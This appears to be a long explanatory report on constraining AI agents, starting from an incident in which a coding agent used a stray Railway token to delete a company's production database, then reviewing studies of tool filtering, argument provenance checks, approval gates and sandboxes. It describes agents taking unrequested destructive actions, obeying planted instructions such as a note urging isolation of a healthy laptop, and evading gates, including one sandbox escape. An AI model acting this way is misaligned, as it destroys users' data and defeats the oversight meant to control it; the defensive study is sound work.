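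Such restrictions require a lot of work from the provider, which has to define permissions for each operation and update them as the API grows. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys, Conversations (classic) permissions* (2026) describes the permissions added to a single product, which can let a key read conversations but not delete users. Customers have to work out in advance what each script needs, and legitimate requests are denied if they grant too little. In brezzy1337's *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a script could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that the script was using an OAuth token without an administrator role, and that a personal token would skip the check. A user in a hurry will take that advice and end up with a token like Crane's.

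Railway promised to make each token's level of access clearer, but it has not added general restrictions on which operations a token allows. In dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer asked in August for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has no such token. The suggested alternative was to use Railway's MCP server and again rely on a written rule, telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

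The MCP server helps because users log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach, and no token has to be stored on disk. But Abdelwahab overstates the protection in claiming that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. PocketOS's agent needed only a shell and a stray token to delete the database, so users also need to keep their other tokens where the agent cannot read them.

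### Delaying the deletion

When a user deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway already kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. The agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway therefore lacked complete mediation, because its safeguard against accidental deletion did not cover every way to delete a volume.

A Railway customer had run into this gap on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. While trying to repair a database, the customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request, though no AI agent or stray token was involved. In antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

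Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May, after the PocketOS incident, that the 48-hour delay on deletion now applied to the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. Had these delays been in place in April, the agent's request would still have succeeded and PocketOS might still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored the volume without waiting for Railway's chief executive. The delay is a hard limit that prevents permanent loss for 48 hours, provided the agent cannot shorten it, but after that the data survives only if somebody noticed the deletion in time.

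Delayed deletion is harder to build than it sounds. Abdelwahab's earlier *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes a background process that marks the volume, notifies administrators, waits, and then removes the data from several systems unless someone cancels. Railway must also store the unwanted data for two more days. The published code still defaulted to the unsafe option, deleting immediately if a request lacked the delay setting or certain details about its origin.

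The delay can look like a malfunction to customers who automate deletion. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the API reported success but the volume stayed in the list, so the customer tried five methods and then filed a bug report. The first request had worked, but the volume wasn't due to be removed until 48 hours had passed. The customer suggested that a message saying "queued for deletion" would have prevented the confusion.

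The delay also doesn't stop the same data from being destroyed in other ways. Another customer lost the tables in a production database to a `DROP SCHEMA` command and asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not undo commands run inside an intact one unless the customer had made backups. The customer complained, with some justification, that Railway's post about PocketOS had suggested broader protection.

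### Keeping backups elsewhere

Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, and Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of them. These backups help when a bad update corrupts data but not when the volume is lost. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and The Deep Dive credits these with PocketOS's recovery. But customers could not restore from them on their own, and for more than 30 hours Crane could not find out whether recovery was possible. The employee who answered the customer on 13 April did not offer the disaster backups.

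A nightly copy of its database stored outside Railway would have reduced PocketOS's loss from three months of data to less than a day. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now explains how to schedule one. Storage costs $0.015 per gigabyte per month, so 100 gigabytes would cost $1.50 a month, plus charges for network traffic. Someone also has to set up the job and regularly test that the copies can be restored.

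Where backups are stored matters as much as how often they are made. Users who follow the guide create the storage in their Railway project, where an agent with an account token might be able to delete it too. Storage at another provider, which the guide also mentions, is safer if the agent cannot find that provider's credentials.

Railway also offers continuous archiving, which can restore a Postgres database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. This helps with mistakes such as `DROP SCHEMA`. But Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* notes that the archive's credential always allows writing, and that anyone who can see a restored database's settings can use that credential to change the archive. An agent that can read those settings could therefore damage the archive too.

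### Asking a person

Crane demanded that providers require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet that standard, because an agent can look it up and include it in the request. Approval by text message or email would have stopped the deletion if the agent had no access to those messages and the recipient recognised the production volume.

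Railway's dashboard already came close to this. It required an administrator for destructive changes, and a second login factor if the user had set one up. Railway's own agent prepares deletions for a user to review instead of carrying them out. In May, the customer danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had wiped a production database. The reply pointed out that the proposed changes were marked "Discarded" and that Railway had never applied them.

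Extending this approval requirement to every API request would disrupt ordinary users' work. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment systems rely on the API to carry out authorised requests without further confirmation. A script that removes hundreds of temporary databases overnight would stall until someone had approved each deletion. A provider could limit the burden by requiring approval only for volumes that the customer has marked as production, but it would have to prevent agents from removing the mark.

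### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and said PocketOS would never have stored the token if Railway had made clear what the token could do. Cooper first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". He later attributed it to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token and to an old endpoint that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page had made the broadest access the easiest choice.

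Other people blamed PocketOS. One participant in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* wrote that customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file". Readers of Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* asked why an agent had the power to delete volumes and why PocketOS let it work so close to production. PocketOS did leave a powerful credential where the agent could read it. Its latest usable backup was also three months old, although Railway's documentation already warned that losing a volume would also destroy its backups.

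These failings don't excuse Railway, which was in the best position to prevent permanent loss. It had already built the delay, and less than two weeks earlier it had seen a customer lose a production volume without that protection. Its quick fix after the incident suggests that little work remained.

Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Its agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested, and Crane quotes Cursor documentation advertising guardrails that can stop commands from altering production. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had enabled them, or whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when The Deep Dive published its report.

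## An experiment in hiding tools from an agent

PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a credential it came across. A company can also limit what its agents find by leaving dangerous tools off the tool lists they receive. In May 2026, Rohith Uppala, an independent researcher, compared hiding tools this way with a written rule in *Prompts Don't Protect*.

Written rules of this kind are common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined how real agent programs constrain their models. For 67% of the constraints that developers applied through prompts, the program never checked whether the model had complied. Ordinary code could have checked 268 of those constraints.

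Uppala assembled 507 tools in MCP format for services such as Stripe, which handles payments, and tagged each with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. Each agent had a role in one domain and permission to use only that domain's tools. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks for which the most suitable tool lay outside the agent's domain. A quarter named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter put a harmless request first. Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions:

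- **No guidance.** The model saw the tools of both domains, between 71 and 182 in all.
- **Written list.** The model saw the same tools, and its prompt named the permitted ones and prohibited all others, however the task was framed.
- **Proxy.** Software between the agent and the tools removed the forbidden ones before the model saw the list.

### The proxy's two checks

The agent carries a signed token that identifies its role, and a policy file lists the domains each role may use. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those in the permitted domains, so the list for an analytics agent never includes the refund tool.

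The proxy checks the domain again when a call arrives, because a model can try to call a tool it was never shown by guessing the tool's name or copying it from an attacker's text. Without this second check, the refund tool would be hidden but still usable. Both checks depend on correct tags, so a payments tool mislabelled "analytics" would pass both.

| Model | Forbidden tool chosen: no guidance | Written list | Proxy | Legitimate requests completed: no guidance | Written list | Proxy |
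|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

The written list helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku 4.5. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund, and the model chose Stripe's refund tool. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of such tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. The list did not help Qwen when the task only implied the forbidden action. Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 52% of those tasks without guidance and in 58% with the list, a difference of three tasks.

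The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a list of tools, and most of that time went to a database query. Uppala measured this on a single machine, so a real network would add more delay. The written list adds overhead too, which Uppala estimates at about 25,000 tokens per request for a registry of 500 tools.

The right-hand half of the table comes from a separate test with 140 legitimate requests. Compared with the written list, the proxy raised Llama's success rate by about 4 points, lowered Qwen's by 12 and hardly changed Haiku's. The proxy never denied a permitted call. The models apparently chose differently because they saw a different set of tools. Operators who add such a filter therefore need to retest the agent's ordinary work, even if the filter makes no mistakes.

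### Forced choices and old models

The zero was certain before the experiment began, because a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list, and the second check would reject the call anyway. Uppala describes the result as true by design. The experiment measured only how well the written list worked, and its design exaggerated that list's failures.

Uppala required the models to call a tool in every adversarial task, so a model with the written list could not decline the refund. It could obey the list only by calling a permitted tool unrelated to the request. In the separate test, where models could also answer without a tool, Uppala included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Haiku called no tool in 99% of them, with both the list and the proxy. This suggests the forced choice accounts for much of Haiku's 11.5%. But Haiku also had low success on legitimate requests, so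 it is unclear whether it was cautious or just seldom called the right tool.

In the same test, Llama called a tool in 71% of the requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, even with the proxy. The main experiment counts a call to the wrong permitted tool as a success, whatever it does, so the zero does not reflect such calls.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are also small models from 2024, and Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025. Newer models follow written prohibitions much better in routine work. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on office tasks that they could not fully complete within the rules. In one task, the rules required the agent to suspend an invoice because it had no contract, but the agent had a tool, reserved for a manager, that would have pushed the invoice through. In 840 runs over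 14 such tasks, the models never used a forbidden tool. However, each group of runs was small enough that a true rate of forbidden tool use of 3.5% to 5.2% could have gone unnoticed, and nobody was attacking the agents.

Results are more mixed across a wider range of models and tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on customer-service work, from Claude Opus 5 down to the old and very small GPT-4.1 Nano. In 8.8% of the trials with explicit prohibitions, the agent broke at least one, for example by attempting a banned call or changing a protected record. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, 15 models whose prompt expressly prohibited deletion tried to delete files in 1.76% of 7,500 trials.

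Where the rule appears matters at least as much as the model's age. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule in the request, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs. When the same rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the harness also urged them to keep going until the task was done. In 98.3% of the violations under that pressure, the rule had appeared in the model's input before it used any of the work tools. Violation rates also varied by model, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

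Uppala put the list in the system prompt, which is close to the best place for it. A strong current model doing routine work would therefore do better than the rates of 4% to 37%, but a weaker one that has to find its rules in a manual could do worse.

### Deciding what to hide

Uppala's roles are broad, so an analytics agent loses every payments tool but keeps every analytics tool, including any its task doesn't need. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tested a narrower list of tools, chosen separately for each task. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written or changed, a model uses the user's request and the tool catalogue to pick the tools the task should need. In one task, the user wanted to know who was invited to an event, and the event's description contained a planted instruction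 to email the attacker. The email call failed because the list held only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit applied these lists to recorded runs of an old model, GPT-4o, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in office, travel and banking tasks. The lists alone cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 10.2%. They also blocked 16.2% of legitimate tasks, mostly because a list lacked a tool the agent needed. When Shavit exempted tools that only read the user's own data, the share of blocked tasks fell to 8.8%, and the lists still stopped just as many attacks at the step that did the damage.

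These losses may be smaller in practice. In a recording, a blocked call counts as a failed task, but a live agent might find another permitted way to finish. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which also picks tools before the agent starts, kept the attack success rate to 6.5% in live runs without reducing task completion.

Logs of the tools an agent normally uses can mislead an operator who is deciding which ones to keep. *PRISM* (2026) studied an operations assistant with 47 tools. One of the assistant's jobs was to find a failed software release in the logs and report the bug. It used its command-line tool in 31% of runs, so an operator relying on usage logs would probably keep that tool. But removing it had no measurable effect, because the assistant read copies of the release logs in cloud storage instead. Removing the tool that reads cloud storage lowered success from 93% to 5%.

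The assistant's detour was harmless, but agents can get around a prohibition in a similar way. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) tested ten effects in one coding agent's set of tools and found that, even with every named tool for each effect removed, five were still achievable through the shell.

A list can also include tools that are more powerful than the task requires, even if none of them are forbidden. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which each task has three ordinary tools and three unnecessarily powerful ones. For instance, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database. All six tools work, but the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error.

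In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's 544 tasks on eight models. Without guidance, Kimi K2.5 resorted to a powerful tool in 87.3% of tasks, GPT-5.2 in 16.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.9%. An instruction to use the least powerful tool, combined with labels showing each tool's power, reduced these figures to 57.0%, 2.4% and 3.3%. Removing the powerful tools would have reduced them to zero without making any task impossible, since the ordinary tools work on the second try. Sonnet often reported the first failure and stopped instead of trying again, and without guidance it completed only 19.9% of tasks.

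### Harmful uses of a permitted tool

Even a well-chosen list leaves the agent with tools that can do damage. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with GrantBox, a test environment that connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 legitimate requests, which needed between five and six tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each given a plausible reason. They planted malicious requests in the material the agents received while working.

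The agents carried out the planted request in 84.8% of cases on average. How an agent planned its work made a difference:

| Model | Attack success when choosing each step as it goes | Attack success when planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Most models can compare a planted request with a plan they made in advance. When they planned first, Gemini and Qwen also resisted attacks on infrastructure and data better than quiet tampering with a user's workspace. Models that noticed such an attack usually asked for confirmation because the damage would be irreversible. But attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure still succeeded in at least 68% of cases for every model in both modes.

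Zhang and colleagues tested the four models without added defences, and all four are at least a generation behind. A newer model may do better, but that depends on the attack. In a small trial by Shavit, GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 planted instructions. But in *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several groups of attacks on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, and the most effective group succeeded every time against an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna.

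The alert agent shows why a list of tools doesn't help here. Suppose an alert reports malware on laptop LT-101. The agent reads the laptop's files, where the intruder has left a note saying that the infection has spread to LT-204 and that it must be isolated immediately. LT-204 is healthy and belongs to the analyst on call, whom the intruder wants to cut off. The agent believes the note and calls the isolation tool on LT-204.

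Isolating infected laptops is the agent's job, so the tool has to be on its list. The call passes the proxy's checks because the agent has the right role and the tool is in the right domain. The gateway rule that protects domain controllers doesn't apply because LT-204 is an ordinary staff laptop. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports the same gap in a test with file deletion. An external check kept every deletion inside the permitted area, but an agent with valid permission made harmful deletions there in 31 of 42 trials.

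The next step is to check a call's arguments as well as its tool. Rule languages, such as the one in Amazon's gateway for tool calls, can do this, and they work well when the policy is precise. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked each call against rules written in a formal language and blocked every forbidden call, with no significant change in task success. But somebody has to know which values are acceptable. When Shavit added limits on arguments to the task lists, successful attacks fell further, from 10.2% to 5.5%. For 61% of the planned steps, however, the request didn't determine any value that the limits could use, often because the agent had to look the value up first. The alert agent has this problem whenever an infection spreads, because nobody can list the affected laptops beforehand.

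### Tracking where each argument came from

A system can instead check where the name "LT-204" came from. The agent may act on the name if it came from the alert, but not if it came from a file that the intruder could edit. With this check, nobody has to decide in advance which laptops are safe to isolate.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, made this approach prominent for language-model agents. Li and colleagues say that CaMeL uses the user's trusted request to determine which steps to take and how data should pass between them. A separate interpreter carries out those steps and keeps untrusted data from changing them. Data also carries permissions, which the system checks at each tool call. For the alert agent, the plan might be to read the alert, examine the machine it names and isolate that machine. The note on LT-101 could not add a step, and its text would not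 gain the alert's permissions.

PACE makes the decision later, just before each call runs, and combines two checks. In the example, it would proceed roughly like this:

1. It freezes the proposed call, "isolate LT-204", so that nothing can change it during the checks.
2. It compares the argument with the values that have appeared so far and finds "LT-204" in a file from the infected laptop, an untrusted source.
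3. It traces whether untrusted data can influence an unsafe action through this call. Here it can, so this check proposes a block.
4. It checks whether the original request authorises this action on this target. The request covers LT-101 only, so this check fails too.
5. It refuses the call and records that the call never ran, so that later checks work from an accurate history.

But genuine discoveries come from the same sources as planted ones. Suppose LT-101's connection log shows that the malware really has spread to a third laptop, LT-117. That name also comes from an untrusted source, so a strict system that protected LT-204 would refuse to isolate LT-117.

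Li and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks in changing environments. The attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks against each model.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | CaMeL | PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
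| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% | 0% | 0% | 63.4% | 0% | 60.5% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 65.0% | 3.8% | 63.6% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 0% | 0% | 74.8% | 0% | 73.6% |

CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 16 to 27 percentage points on AgentDojo and eliminated nearly all completions on AgentDyn, probably because a plan fixed at the start works poorly in a changing environment. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves to compare it with their own competing design, so a version that its creators had adapted to these benchmarks might do better.

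By comparison, PACE appears to lower completion very little, by at most three points across the full set of benchmarks. The losses were larger in a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues switched parts of PACE on and off over a smaller set of cases. The complete system lowered completion from 66.7% to 33.3% on AgentDyn and from 76.8% to 67.2% on AgentDojo. The check on where data came from caused by far the larger loss. On its own, it reduced completion to 13.6% on AgentDojo and to zero on AgentDyn.

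PACE recovers many of these tasks by letting the authorisation check overrule the origin check. If the analyst had asked the agent to isolate LT-101 and every machine it had infected, PACE could let the agent isolate LT-117. But it might also let the agent isolate LT-204, which is infected according to the note. Li and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a blocked call can mean losing the guaranteed separation between untrusted data and unsafe actions. They proved that guarantee for a stricter version of PACE but used the more permissive version in all their experiments.

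Tracking also works only while the system can recognise a value. PACE's guarantee doesn't cover text the model has reworded. If the intruder's note said "the on-call analyst's laptop" and the agent searched the company's inventory for "duty responder", the origin check might find no match, and the name LT-204 would come from the inventory, which the company trusts. The authorisation check could still refuse the call if the original request was narrow enough to exclude that laptop.

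## An experiment with an approval gate and a sandbox

Checks on a call's arguments work only if software can tell what the call will do. That is hard when the tool is a shell, because one command can do almost anything and an agent can write the same command in many ways. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) put an approval gate and an operating-system sandbox between an agent and a Windows computer and measured what each stopped. The study assumes the agent is working for an attacker, can send any command, and can alter a file after getting approval to run it. The agent cannot change the gate, the gate's rules or the log, because all three are outside the area it can write to.

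### Four roles and two kinds of request

The system divides the work so that no component can both propose an action and approve it:

1. A planner drafts the action.
2. A gate compares it with a file of 17 rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person has to approve the action on the spot. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses.
3. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
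4. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Accountants call this principle separation of duties and use it to keep one employee from both requesting and authorising a payment. *L3M* (2026) applies it to software builds by having one agent build a program and another run it, with an approval that specifies the exact bytes. The principle fails if agents can approve each other's requests, a risk Jing mentions but does not test.

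An agent can submit an action as shell text, such as `del ..\old\report.txt`. The gate then has to interpret `del` and work out which folder the two dots refer to. The agent can instead submit a typed request, with separate fields for the operation (from a fixed list), the full path (such as `C:\work\old\report.txt`) and any arguments. The gate can compare each field with its rules without parsing the request.

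A version that accepted only typed requests let through 4 of 18 attacks, too few for a useful comparison with the other versions. The full system also accepts shell text, which is harder to judge, so an agent trying to evade the rules can still use it.

### Approvals for exact bytes

An approval covers one file, exactly as it was when the gate examined it. The gate computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes that changes if anyone edits the file. The gate and the executor compute the digest again before the file runs, and a mismatch prevents the file from running. The executor also marks each approval as used, so no approval can be used twice.

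If the alert agent gets approval for a script that isolates laptop LT-101, then edits the script to name DC01 instead, the digests no longer match and the script does not run. The agent also cannot reuse the old approval to run the original script again a week later, when somebody has cleaned LT-101 and its owner needs it.

Much of the software that developers use to run agents lacks this protection. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten such products. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the approved action was the one that ran. Three passed and one passed in part. In the other four, another piece of code or a party able to resume the paused run could change the action after approval. Five mechanisms also ran an approved action twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state.

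Whoever grants an exact approval can still be misled about the action. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. When the models saw the agent's own description of each action, they caught 30% of attacks. When trusted software generated the description from the action itself, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Human approvers may respond differently.

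A digest also covers only the file it came from. If the isolation script reads its target from a separate list, the agent can add DC01 to that list without changing the approved script. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often this kind of change happens in ordinary development. In the history of 20 public software projects, 542 saved changes affected a file that an approved run would read, and 296 of them left the approved file unchanged. One project accounted for 130 of the 296, so the typical share may be lower.

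The remedy is to tie the approval to every file the run is set up to read. In those projects, that would have meant a new approval after about one change in ten. But this requires a list of those files. Hossen had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, make the lists, which covered all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the failures involved Terraform, a tool that creates cloud infrastructure from text files. Claude Code's lists included none of the 42 Terraform files and gave no sign that anything was missing. Hossen therefore recommends that the gate check the agent's list against independent evidence, such as the files the deployment tool reports reading.

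Single-use approvals can also allow a duplicate action, because the agent can ask again. If it gets no reply after isolating LT-101, it may request the same isolation again, and a gate that records only used approvals will issue a new one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested agents on high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, for instance because a confirmation got lost. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. To prevent a second action, the system needs a lasting record of what the person approved and how many times it may happen. Using such a record added about a millisecond. The target service must also detect repeated requests, or a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a duplicate.

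### What each layer stopped

Jing wrote 313 test cases and fixed them before evaluating any version of the system:

- 54 ordinary tasks that the agent should be able to do
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 evasion attempts from 15 families, which express a forbidden action in a form that simple rules may not recognise
- 31 attacks on the approval process, such as altering an approved file or reusing an approval
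- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file, to see whether the system refuses actions when part of it is broken

Five of the evasion attempts could not run on any version because the shell rejects them, which leaves 117. An attack counts as successful if the system permitted it. A response of "ask" also counts as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent might approve its own request.

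| Version | Evasion attempts permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Text-matching gate | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full gate | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full gate, with a file check just before running | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, with the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

Matching command text against rules stopped 64 evasion attempts. The full gate stopped another 15, but it added several features at once, including typed requests and refusal on errors, so it is unclear which of them helped. The file check made no difference to evasion, since it addresses a different problem, but it raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the 36 remaining evasion attempts.

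The system's author also wrote the attacks, so these percentages may not hold for attacks written by someone else. The differences between versions are more reliable, because every version faced the same 117 attempts and no added layer let through an attempt that an earlier version had stopped.

### Why the sandbox caught what the gate missed

The gate checks a description of an action, while the operating system carries out the action itself. A file path can be written in several ways, and a program can delete a file without using any command that the rules mention. But Windows has to identify the file before it can open or delete it, so a limit applied at that point doesn't depend on how the agent phrased the command. Such a limit also comes closer to Anderson's requirement that a program have no way around the check.

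Jing does not name the sandbox, but its two settings, "workspace-write" and "danger-full-access", share their names with modes of Codex. According to OpenAI, Codex in workspace-write mode can read files but edit only within its workspace, the folder it is working in. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that Windows allows a write only if both the user's account and a special identity created by the sandbox have permission. That identity can write to the workspace and little else. Any program that the agent's command starts inherits the restriction.

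OpenAI's first, much weaker attempt to block network access changed the settings that tell programs where to send their traffic, directing it to a dead address. Many programs respect those settings, but any program can ignore them, so the protection worked like a written rule. Wiesen calls it "advisory". To get a hard limit, OpenAI had to run the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts and add a firewall rule against one of those accounts.

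The 7.7% came from a software model that predicted what the sandbox would block. Jing then ran 94 of the evasion attempts in the real sandbox, and 66 of them produced a usable test. Five of the 66 (7.6%) had a real effect. The two rates are close by coincidence, because the model had also predicted five successes and was wrong about all five.

Three of the real successes deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox permits it. Leftover test files spoiled the fourth result. In the fifth, a command escaped the sandbox and deleted a file outside the workspace, on another drive, without any error. The sandbox blocked all writes outside the workspace, but it blocked deletions there only on the workspace's own drive. The software model was built on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing also blocks deleting.

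When the same attempts ran with the sandbox switched off, 45 of 88 went from refused to executed, and none went the other way. Switching it off also removed the approval step for wider access, so the sandbox alone may not explain the whole difference.

The gate is still useful because a sandbox checks where a file is, but not whether deleting it from the workspace is a good idea. If the alert agent is allowed to contact the isolation service, the sandbox will pass a request to isolate DC01 as ordinary network traffic, and only a gate that reads the request can refuse it. The study does not show how many of the 79 attempts that the gate stopped would have failed in the sandbox anyway, because no version in the main comparison had a sandbox without a gate.

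### The comparison with a written rule

Jing also tested a prompt alone, instructing three models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then decided on commands from 150 of the cases, five times each. The table uses each model's majority decision.

| System | Evasion attempts permitted | Ordinary tasks not executed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with the prompt | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
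| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the prompt | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra with the prompt | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Gate and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

These results depend heavily on counting "ask" as execution. The prompt told the models to seek approval, so a model that asked was following the rule, but the study scored it as a failure. GPT-6 Astra never refused. It chose "execute" in 67.3% of its 750 decisions and "ask" in the other 32.7%, or about 245. Even if all of those requests had concerned openly dangerous operations or evasion attempts, the model would still have chosen "execute" in about 200 of the 445 decisions in those two groups, so it ignored the rule in at least 45% of them. That is a bad result for a written rule, but it falls far short of showing that the rule failed 100% of the time.

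The same convention makes the prompts look more convenient than they were. On ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of decisions and DeepSeek in 62.7%. The table counts those decisions as executed, although each request would have interrupted somebody. The convention probably overstates the danger with the gate, because the gate refuses any request that nobody answers.

The samples also differ, because the models were tested on 150 selected cases and the gate on all 313. The models' results are majority votes over five attempts, while the gate decided each case once. Unreadable replies from a model counted as not executing, and Claude Opus 5 gave 16 of them in 150 decisions on ordinary tasks. The models with the prompt had no sandbox, so the full gate's 30.8% is a fairer comparison than 7.7%. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but treating "ask"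 differently could narrow it considerably.

The evidence is stronger that the models were inconsistent. With randomness set to its minimum, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The gate's rules always give the same answer to the same request, which makes the gate's mistakes easier to find and fix.

### The costs of the gate and sandbox

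The system required 1,635 lines of Python and the 17 rules. That count apparently excludes the sandbox, which can be a large project too. Wiesen describes one sandbox with its own setup program, another program to launch commands, extra user accounts and firewall rules. Installing all of this requires an administrator's permission.

The sandbox caused all the false denials. The software model's initial rate was 20.4% of ordinary tasks, but Jing found that it had treated five harmless reads as writes. The corrected figure is 6 of 54, or 11.1%. The gate's rules allowed writing to the workspace and to a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder. The gate therefore approved some tasks that the sandbox then blocked. An operator could prevent many of these false denials by giving both components the same list of folders, without making either more permissive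 than intended.

Checks slowed as the log grew. With an empty log, a check took 4 to 6 milliseconds. A system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries in a month or two, and at that size just finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds, because the software read the whole log each time. Reading backwards from the newest entry cut this to 0.83 milliseconds. Very old entries still took 228 milliseconds to find, and an attacker could slow the system down by requesting them repeatedly.

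The gate uses no language model, so it has no model fees. The three prompted models cost $0.22 per decision on average, and the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. At 300 decisions a day, the average comes to $66 a day. A company could avoid most of that cost by choosing a cheap model, so consistency is a stronger argument for fixed rules than saving on fees.

### Defects in the enforcing code

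The gate, executor and log had four defects of their own. Design review found none of them, and the benchmark found all four:

- Two branches of the code for typed requests used a variable that did not exist, so they always failed. The gate turned each failure into a denial.
- When several processes wrote to the log at once, entries disappeared: 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight.
- An approval covered the request but not the contents of the file, so an agent could get approval for one file and put another in its place.
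- An approval could work more than once.

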